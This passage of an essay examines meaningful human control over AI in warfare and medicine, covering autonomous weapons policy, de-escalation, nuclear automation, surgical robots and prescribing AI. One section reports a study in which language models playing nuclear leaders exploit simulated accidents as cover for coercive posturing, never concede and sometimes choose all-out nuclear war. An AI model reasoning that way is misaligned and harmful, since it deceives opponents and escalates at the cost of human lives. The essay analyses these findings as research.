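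Since such tools don't fire at anything, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover them. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a 2024 chapter on the law, extends the idea of meaningful human control to military AI in general and puts more emphasis on the stages before anyone uses it. For a program like Lavender, those stages would include setting the level of certainty required to mark someone. Whoever sets that threshold may affect more lives than any analyst who approves the results.

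### Doubts about the person at the screen

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic wants a taxonomy of the roles people play around these systems. This would correct a weakness of the five levels, which describe only the last person involved before the attack. In the school case, an engineer might have noticed that the training pictures contained no schools, an intelligence officer might have updated an old map, and a lawyer might have asked when anyone last looked at the building. The operator probably could not have done any of these things, and a rule that requires only human approval of the strike would not cover them.

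Naming more roles can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels responsible. A useful taxonomy would therefore state which errors each person is expected to catch and whether they have the means to catch them. If the intelligence officer is responsible for the map, she needs the authority to delay an attack until somebody has checked the map.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz has a more basic doubt about whether operators of such systems can exercise moral agency at all. If they can't, the third of Amoroso and Tamburrini's functions fails even when operators catch errors and courts can punish them. One reason for this doubt is that an analyst who looks at a name, a score and a coloured outline all day may stop thinking of the people he approves for killing as people. Extra time wouldn't necessarily change that, because he might spend it looking at more scores.

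Schwarz's doubt is convincing when an officer handles hundreds of names a day. It is less convincing when the officer can spend an afternoon on one building, talk to a colleague who knows the street, and refuse the attack without harming her career. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of work on military teams that recommends that designers provide such conditions, including time, information and awareness of the situation. If Schwarz is right about the first case and wrong about the second, the remedy is to have each person make fewer decisions, whereas armies want these tools so that each person can make more.

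Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons would obey the law better than soldiers do. This position is harder to defend than a worry about errors, because it may require giving up a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. The engineer Ronald Arkin has long hoped for such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that he suggested machines could hold their fire more readily than soldiers and would not act from fear or anger, although he did not assume that the attempt to build them would succeed.

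One argument for objecting anyway concerns people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. The law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is washing in a river but doesn't require it, and some soldiers wouldn't. A machine that follows the law and its orders perfectly would shoot every time, unless somebody had thought of that case. Miller argues that machines can't recognise moral properties and can only follow stand-ins for them, such as a rule to shoot armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to others. That rule would protect the man in the river because he isn't wearing a uniform, which has nothing to do with mercy.

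The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon is disrespectful because nobody decides whether the particular person attacked should live or die. Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The comparison doesn't help much, because nobody sends the lion, whereas people launch the robot and can show disrespect by the way they arrange a killing.

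Artillery is a bigger problem for Sparrow. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away doesn't decide about any particular man in it, yet few people think that artillery violates its victims' dignity in a special way. Sparrow's defenders could reply that the gunner decides to attack that trench now, while the robot sorts people into those it will kill and those it won't. This difference is real but seems too small to outweigh many civilian lives. If a weapon reliably halved the number of villagers killed in an attack, the villagers could fairly ask why they should face a greater risk without it to protect the dignity of the soldiers under attack. Nobody has yet shown that such a weapon exists for fighting among civilians.

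### Where the rules stand

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person in the loop. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, the 2012 version was cautious in practice. It let weapons select targets unsupervised only for non-lethal, non-physical attacks on objects, such as electronic jamming. Supervised weapons could defend bases and ships against sudden or massive attacks, but couldn't select people as targets. Senior officials could waive these limits.

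The policy may now become looser. In early June 2026, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon had quietly revised its doctrine on targeting. NDTV reports that the new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the possibility that the speed of future wars will require completely autonomous systems.

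In the table's terms, this would be a move from level 3 or higher to level 4, and perhaps eventually to level 5. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply described current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which is not expected to exist for another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

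The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The delegates' current wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", suits a differentiated approach, since what is appropriate on a ship isn't appropriate over a town. But unless states also agree on something like bridge rules, each will judge for itself what its context requires.

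Before the review conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which depends heavily on armed drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

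The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates eventually agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group until 2028 to recommend whether its instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said binding rules were still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and reminded states that 163 of them had voted in a UN committee a month earlier to call for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reports.

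Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention if the talks within it fail, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). States also went outside the convention to negotiate the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons could do the same without the consent of Russia, Israel or the United States, but the resulting treaty would not bind those three unless they joined it.

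## War: whether tighter control makes de-escalation harder

Di Nucci's claim about de-escalation, in which two sides step back from a wider conflict, suggests that firmer human control can also make war more dangerous. Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons assume that it makes war less dangerous. The abstract of *Too Much Control* doesn't give his reasoning, so the argument below is a reconstruction and may differ from his.

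### How a believable mistake could end a crisis

Suppose a missile from one country hits a radar station in another. The leaders of the second country don't want a war, but they will look weak if they do nothing. The first country says the launch was a mistake. If people can believe this, the second country can accept an apology, and the first can offer one without seeming to give in. The argument would then be:

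1. The more firmly others believe that a government controls its weapons, the harder it is for them to believe that one of its attacks was a mistake.
2. If both sides can treat an attack as a mistake, they can step back without losing face.
3. So tighter control can remove a way out of a crisis.

If this is right, tighter control does harm by removing a useful uncertainty, as a work phone does when it shows a manager exactly where an employee who arrived late had been.

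Tighter control of weapons could make war more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a tense month there is a 1 per cent chance that country A attacks country B on purpose, and a 1 per cent chance that A launches a missile by accident. If a missile arrives, B should think the two explanations equally likely. Suppose also that B retaliates only if it thinks a deliberate attack is more likely than an accident. B then holds back, and there is no war. Now suppose A improves its control and cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1 per cent. The chance of any launch falls from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent, but if a missile does arrive, the chance that it was an accident is only one in eleven, so B retaliates. The chance of war has therefore risen from zero to 1.1 per cent.

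The first premise is about how firmly a government controls its forces. That isn't the same as having a person approve each attack, which many supporters of meaningful human control want. An officer who has to approve every target can still misread a screen. A state that required this approval would find it harder to say that a machine had attacked by itself, but it could still say that an officer had made a mistake.

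### A drone near Iran and a missile in Pakistan

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The two countries disagreed about whether it had been in international or Iranian airspace. President Trump told reporters that day that a general or somebody else in Iran had probably shot it down by mistake. Iran's Revolutionary Guards rejected this excuse and said they had shot the drone down deliberately, as a message to the United States.

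The United States prepared air strikes that evening, but Trump called them off, explaining the next day that the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) reports that the United States responded with a cyberattack instead, and quotes Trump as saying it made a big difference that "we had nobody in the drone". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise concludes that the shootdown didn't start a war because the aircraft was a drone.

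The appearance of error therefore seems to have mattered little. It may have made restraint easier to defend at home, but Trump's talk of a mistake didn't stop the preparations for a strike, and he said he cancelled it because of the number of people it would kill. The case does show that a leader who wants to de-escalate can suggest a mistake without good evidence, even if the other side denies it. If so, B's leaders need an explanation they can give in public more than they need to believe it.

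The restraint of 2019 didn't settle the dispute between the United States and Iran either. By the spring of 2026 the two countries had been at war, and Iran had shot down two dozen American Reaper drones, together worth more than $700 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

An accident was much easier to believe in March 2022, when an Indian missile flew more than a hundred kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan protested publicly the next day. The day after that, India's defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch, called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan rejected India's internal inquiry and demanded a joint one, but it didn't retaliate. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures.

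This case supports the second premise better, because both governments had an account of the launch that didn't require a military response. But the facts also pointed to an accident, since there was no crisis at the time, a single missile had arrived without a warhead going off, and no other attack followed. Pakistan might have shown the same restraint if India had said nothing more. Better Indian control also seems unlikely to have made things worse, since its most obvious effect would have been to prevent the launch.

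### War games with and without a crew

Two incidents in 2015 suggest that a country can let an attack pass even if it doesn't think the attack was a mistake. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the attack. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

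The two incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg designed war games in which only the aircraft changed. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, in whose scenario all four people on board had died.

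None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, whereas all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off", but the teams that lost crews still looked for limited targets, such as a single missile site or military hangars.

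Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. The officers could choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

In the discussions Lin-Greenberg reports, the players who lost a drone held back because it was cheap and uncrewed and because they feared starting a war. They assumed Katunia was hostile, not mistaken, and worried that it would attack again. This is a problem for the reconstructed argument, since it suggests that states have a more important way to avoid escalation that doesn't depend on anybody's poor control. But an excuse may matter more when people have died. To test this, a researcher could tell some of the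 teams that lost a crew that Katunia had apologised for an unauthorised launch, and vary how well Katunia was said to control its forces.

Drones could also make small clashes more common. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected no retaliation, so a rule that keeps one shootdown from leading to war may also make the next one more likely. At an event covered in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones lead to more frequent but usually less intense confrontations. Di Nucci's *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* suggests that if drones do make war easier, the main reason may be domestic and international politics rather than a wish to save lives.

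Surveys provide less evidence on whether people would accept "the machine did it" as an excuse. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied how autonomous the weapons were and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Another survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depend strongly on whether they think the weapons make more errors than human-operated systems.

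These experiments mainly test whether the public will support such weapons and whom it will blame for their errors. De-escalation depends on how the side that was attacked responds, and people there may accept that software failed but still blame the government that deployed it. In the most useful experiment, some participants would read that a foreign machine had killed some of their own country's soldiers, and others would read that a foreign officer had done it. Researchers would then compare how much each group wanted to retaliate.

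### When doubtful control becomes a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling described how a government can use uncertainty to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war over a piece of territory is hard to believe, because the war would also destroy the country making the threat. But the government could create a risk of a war it would never choose, by putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior officers launch them. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never accept certain destruction might accept a 2 per cent risk of it, and the opponent, facing the same risk, may prefer to give up the territory.

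*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent a crash. Handing the decision to launch to a computer is similar, because the computer will not factor in the harm a nuclear war would cause unless somebody has programmed it to.

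The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. That officer would still make the final decision, but the leaders would have no way to call.

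Schwartz and Horowitz tested their theory on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats, which it would carry out either through an automated system or by human decision. All three experiments gave at least some evidence that automated threats are more believable or effective, although Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". They don't recommend such systems, which they consider extremely dangerous. As they explain in War on the Rocks, an invader might use one to keep NATO from helping the invaded country.

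Doubts about a government's control may therefore help both sides calm down after an attack, because the government can say it couldn't stop it. But a government with a reputation for poor control could also use it before an attack, warning that it may not be able to stop one in order to pressure the other side to give way. Aggressive governments are the most likely to make this threat. The reconstructed argument includes only the effect after an attack.

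Giving up control might calm a crisis in another way. Some defenders of nuclear automation say that fast or stealthy missiles leave leaders so little time that they may decide rashly. If leaders knew that an automatic system would retaliate even after their deaths, they might wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the same system could malfunction or be hacked, and it might act before anyone noticed. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the 2010 stock market crash, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars in minutes. The damage from a mistaken nuclear strike could not be reversed as those losses were.

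### Accidents between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents into simulated nuclear crises. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. That model was told it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

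Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that the accident "provides a 'madman' window", since its opponent might now think it would escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that if its opponent mistook an accident for a deliberate act, the mistake might give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. This is closer to Schelling's idea than to the reconstructed argument, because the models planned to use the accidents to pressure their opponents.

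Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and, in the other, a wider nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

These results are weak evidence of how people would use a believable mistake. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents reduced their aggression after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. An excuse is useful to leaders who want to back down, and these models hardly ever backed down. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All three models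 are now out of date, so newer ones might behave differently. More importantly, Payne didn't vary how likely an opponent should think an accident was, so the simulation can't show whether tighter control would have made de-escalation easier or harder.

### Poor control and the accidents it causes

A country needs an excuse only after something has gone wrong, and poor control is often the cause. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. Better control from Moscow would have prevented this. Lin-Greenberg writes that the shootdown nearly led to American strikes on air defence sites on the island. President Kennedy said that the United States should destroy the sites from the air if anyone fired on more of its planes.

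An accident does harm even if the other side forgives it. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after mistaking it for a fighter jet. According to Lawfare, the crew fired despite contradictory data, such as the fact that a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane. The official American report called it "a tragic and regrettable accident". Iran's government didn't believe this, but all 290 people would still have died if it had. In the invented example, A's better control prevented nine out of ten accidental launches. A fair comparison has to count both the people those missiles would have killed and the wars that excuses might have prevented.

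A Soviet false alarm supports a different version of Di Nucci's claim. On 26 September 1983, the early-warning system Oko mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for an American missile launch. The Soviet Union was expecting retaliation because its forces had shot down a South Korean airliner 25 days earlier, killing 269 people, including an American congressman (*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, Oxford Political Review, 2026). But the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had learned that a real first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles. He decided the computer was wrong and didn't report an attack to his superiors.

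If the rules had forced Petrov to pass on every alarm, his superiors would have had more control over him, and the Soviet leaders might have had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. This would have been too much control over a person. Supporters of meaningful human control want people to have the power Petrov had to overrule the machine.

### Liars and doubts about intent

If B never retaliates when an accident is plausible, A can attack on purpose and claim it was an accident. Suppose that, in the invented example, this raises the chance of a deliberate attack from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Only 40 per cent of launches are then accidental, so B stops believing in accidents and retaliates. The chance of war becomes 2.5 per cent, more than twice what it was under tight control. Loose control keeps the peace in this example only if few governments abuse the excuse.

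An honest government can try to prove that it is telling the truth by warning the other side while the missile is still in the air, sharing its launch records, letting foreign investigators in, or punishing the people responsible. India punished the people responsible, but it did not warn Pakistan during the flight, and it refused Pakistan's demand for a joint inquiry. Most of these steps require good control, because somebody has to notice the launch at once, the system has to record who did what, and an inquiry has to be able to trace the error to a person.

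Tighter control makes an accidental launch less likely, so other countries have more reason to suspect an attack when a missile arrives. But it also gives the government better evidence if the launch was an accident, which weakens the argument that tighter control makes de-escalation harder. A state with poor control over its forces can more plausibly say "it was a mistake" at first, but it may be unable to show that this is true.

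De-escalation may also depend more on doubts about a government's intentions than on doubts about its control. A government with perfect control of its missiles can destroy an empty hangar at night and say nothing about it. The other side knows that the strike was deliberate but can still treat the matter as closed. Similarly, Russia could ignore the loss of its drone in 2015 without anyone claiming that Turkey had fired by mistake. Both sides also need weapons they can stop if they are to end the fighting. If a loitering munition hits a barracks an hour after a ceasefire begins, an apology may not save the ceasefire.

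Part of the argument holds up despite these objections, and it is mostly about what governments say in public. If a government insists that an officer approves every strike, its rivals won't believe it when it says that a strike was caused by a malfunction. It could avoid this without loosening its control over any weapon, by admitting beforehand that its systems sometimes fail and agreeing with its rivals on how to report failures.

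## Health: what control by clinicians requires

A patient can refuse treatment, whereas people who live near a military target have no say in how the attacker controls its weapons. Doctors also have a duty to act for the patient's benefit. A clinician who prevents every error an AI might make can therefore still do wrong if the patient never agreed to the treatment or if the extra control delayed it.

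The safe default when nobody responds also differs between war and medicine. A munition over a town should hold off, but a patient with a burst artery may die if the machine treating them has to wait for approval before each step.

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, point out that many people take part in a medical decision, often without knowing what its effects will be, and that they don't all value the same things. Medicine also has its own rules on evidence, consent and liability, which any new machine has to comply with. Suppose a program recommends removing a singer's larynx because that gives her the best chance of being alive in five years, but she would accept a somewhat lower chance with radiotherapy to keep her voice. The recommendation is wrong for her even if the program is right about survival. Her doctor can correct it only if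 he has asked her what she wants and knows that the program ranks treatments by survival alone.

Hille and colleagues searched for works on health, published up to September 2021, that used the term "meaningful human control". They found 42, and 28 of these discussed the idea in only one or two paragraphs. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 didn't mention what the control was for. When authors said who should be in control, they usually named clinicians (25 mentions) and seldom patients (five). Only eight works discussed the tracking and tracing conditions. Hille and colleagues conclude that there is no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. Their search ended before chatbots became common in medicine, so the counts are old. The handbook has since added chapters on medical decisions and surgery.

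They propose to divide the work into enabling, enacting and evaluating control. If a hospital buys an alarm for blood poisoning, its developers and the lawmakers enable control, the doctors and nurses enact it, and somebody should evaluate whether the staff catch false alarms. Hardly any of the works they reviewed said who should do the evaluating. This division is useful for finding gaps, though it doesn't tell a hospital how much control is enough. *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023), a summary of the review, also warns of "MHC-washing", in which an organisation uses the term to make a product look acceptable. Even excellent control over a program doesn't show that a hospital should be using it.

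In the handbook's chapter on this subject, *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor who makes decisions together with a program. They think it can be wrong to hold her individually responsible if she doesn't fully understand how the program reached its suggestion or how good its training data were. But they also think that people may need to be responsible, and feel responsible, if medicine is to keep its standards. They therefore propose arranging the decision so that it becomes acceptable to hold the doctor responsible. Abbink and colleagues also want control to come before accountability. Holding the doctor accountable first would make her a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

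### Sewing a bowel at four levels of autonomy

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues ask what a surgeon must do to stay in control at each level of the autonomy scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Suppose a surgeon has removed a diseased piece of bowel and must sew the two ends together. If the join leaks, the patient could die.

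- Level 0: the robot copies her hand movements, scaling them down and filtering out tremor. She makes every stitch herself and can see at once if the robot isn't doing what she meant.
- Level 1: the robot constrains her. If she steers the needle towards a blood vessel that the robot treats as forbidden, the controls resist. She must be able to override this and have enough time and information to judge when she should. If the robot drew the forbidden region itself, using something it learned from data, she has to check it more often than a region she drew.
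- Level 2: she tells the robot to sew the join and watches with her hands off the controls. She has to notice a bad stitch and stop the robot in time.
- Level 3: the robot also works out where the stitches should go, and she approves its plan or chooses among several. To do this competently, she has to understand why it proposes them and have time to compare them.

At levels 4 and 5, a robot would perform a whole operation, supervised by a surgeon only at level 4. In 2019, Ficuciello and colleagues thought these levels were too far off to discuss usefully.

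The example is realistic. An experimental robot called STAR has sewn the intestines of anaesthetised pigs. It follows fluorescent markers in the tissue, plans the stitches, adjusts the plan as the bowel moves and limits the tension on the thread. The robot did better than expert surgeons on several measures of the join. It operates at level 2 when sewing and level 3 when planning.

ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for an artificial hip, is also at level 2. In a comparison of 78 hip operations, none of the thigh bones milled by the robot fractured during surgery, and the implants fitted better than those in bones prepared by hand. The surgeon who supervises STAR has to look more often, because the bowel, unlike the thigh bone, shifts with every breath, and also has to judge whether the robot has adapted properly to unexpected movement. Because two robots at the same level can require quite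 different amounts of attention, Amoroso and Tamburrini extend their differentiated approach from weapons to surgical robots in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021).

Researchers also disagree about which level a robot or task belongs to. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026), 86 per cent of cleared robots are at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3. In that count, the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is at level 1, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini put it at level 0 because the surgeon controls every movement. The disagreement is bigger for bone milling, which Ficuciello and colleagues put at level 2 and *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts at level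 4. A hospital therefore can't tell from a robot's level what its surgeons have to do.

A robot's appearance doesn't show how autonomous it is. In 2026, surgeons in San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from large animals. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reports that the surgeons controlled the robots remotely throughout, so the robots had level 0 autonomy.

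### An appendix, five gates and a missing expert

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a model to operate robot arms using recordings of surgeons. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing an appendix in four live rabbits. Two robot arms then attempted the operation on four other rabbits and completed it in three. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops the system, and four rabbits are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

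A surgeon supervised and told the robot which phase of the operation it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The robot could use electric current to cut only if five conditions were met: the model's signal exceeded a threshold, the model made two requests in a row, the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock permitted it. A stray signal alone would not burn anything. But only the person watching could tell if the closed jaw was holding the wrong tissue.

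Yee and colleagues had meant to automate the choice of phase. They gave it back to the surgeon because the software for recognising the phases stopped working properly with the endoscope they used on the live animals. Although the surgeon's choice looks like another safeguard, better software would remove it. If a hospital wants the surgeon to decide when the robot moves on to cutting, it should require this explicitly rather than rely on the software's limitations.

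A harder problem arises in microsurgery, where surgeons join blood vessels so small that few people can do it well. Automating this could let less experienced surgeons treat patients who now go untreated. But Ficuciello and colleagues point out that perhaps only the most experienced microsurgeons can tell when a robot is sewing such a vessel badly. If the law required an expert at every operation, the robot would do little to relieve the shortage of experts, but if it didn't, the supervisor might have only nominal control. It might help to train people to recognise bad stitches even if they can't make good ones, just as a music critic can hear a wrong note on an instrument she can't play. But a supervisor may have to take over from the robot, and someone with only this training couldn't do that well.

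In some emergencies, Ficuciello and colleagues would consider giving up human control altogether. If an aneurysm bursts, a robot might one day stop the bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. They suggest a new level between 3 and 4 at which a robot could plan and carry out a limited task without anyone's permission. In a milder version, the robot would act unless the surgeon vetoed it in the short time available. The handbook chapter *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) again names emergencies and microsurgery as areas where keeping control may conflict with helping the patient.

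This case is like that of the warship's gun, and the same limits should apply. The robot's task would need to be narrow, and we would need good evidence that the robot performs it better than a surgeon who has to approve each step. No such robot existed in 2019. If the patient is conscious beforehand, she should also know about the arrangement, since Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that consent to robotic surgery may have to cover what the surgeon can override. If the surgeon can't answer her questions about the robot, an engineer should.

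After an injury, responsibility can be traced as it was for the pilot with the collision-avoidance system. The surgeon is responsible if she looked away and watching would have prevented the leak. Otherwise, the manufacturer may be responsible.

### Software that advises and software that acts

Most diagnostic software makes a recommendation to a doctor, who then decides, but a few systems act alone. Since 2018, American clinics have been able to use a program, first sold as IDx-DR, that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It determines whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor looking at the photographs. In the trial that led to its approval, conducted at ten primary care sites, it detected 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 91 per cent of those who didn't.

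People exercise a lot of control over this program in advance, although nobody is in the loop when it makes a diagnosis. It looks for one disease in one group of patients, and the worst it can do is miss that disease or send somebody to a specialist unnecessarily. Its maker has said it accepts liability for the diagnosis, so responsibility can be traced too. A family doctor who can't interpret retinal photographs would add little by signing each result.

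Prescribing is riskier, because the wrong drug can harm a patient directly. In January 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient who already takes one of about 190 common drugs for a chronic condition answers the system's questions, and the system can then renew the prescription without a doctor. The list excludes controlled substances, such as strong painkillers and stimulants for attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system worked alone in that class. The system passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the AI.

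The pilot has sensible limits. A doctor originally chose the drug, and patients who can't get an appointment may otherwise run out of it. Clinicians' control depends partly on what the system does when the facts have changed since that doctor's decision. A woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has become pregnant should stop, because the drug can injure the fetus. If the system asks about pregnancy and refers her to a doctor, it responds to this new reason to stop. If she doesn't know she is pregnant, the system will renew the drug, but a busy doctor renewing it by phone might too.

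The evidence for letting the AI act alone is weaker than it sounds. Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, but these were urgent-care cases, not renewals, and the AI and the doctors could both have been wrong. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals during the review period, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit), or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, but Utah would have to keep checking a sample of renewals after doctors stop reviewing every one.

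An advisory program may not leave people with more control than a system like Utah's. A doctor who approves forty suggested renewals between two appointments may have only nominal control, and her approval makes it less likely that anybody else will check. The advantage of an advisory program depends on the doctor having something to add, such as what the patient told her last week about feeling dizzy. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that people lose control over medical AI when others unduly discount what patients and clinicians know. If the doctor ignores the dizziness because the program rates the drug as safe, her review adds no control.

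### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale, which covers most diagnostic software and surgical robots. Under Article 14, the provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

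- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The term "safe state" matters in surgery because stopping a robot while its needle is through an artery doesn't make the patient safe. The bowel robot should perhaps finish or release the stitch before stopping.

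The Act also requires the hospital, as the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But Article 14 doesn't require anybody to approve each output, so a system that renews prescriptions on its own could arguably comply if trained staff monitored it and could stop it. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision, so a radiologist with ten seconds per image might have every ability Article 14 lists but too little time to use any of them. It also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch.

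These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For some uses of AI in health that the Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Until the duties apply to medical devices, Europe's existing rules on those devices still require manufacturers to show that a product is safe and works.

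*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) calls the Act necessary but not sufficient, because the Act mainly addresses whether a system is safe to operate and leaves that question to providers and deployers. Whether a treatment is in a patient's interest is a separate question for her and her doctor. The singer's program might pass every safety test, and she and her doctor would still have to decide whether its treatment was in her interest.

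### Whether doctors catch the machine's mistakes

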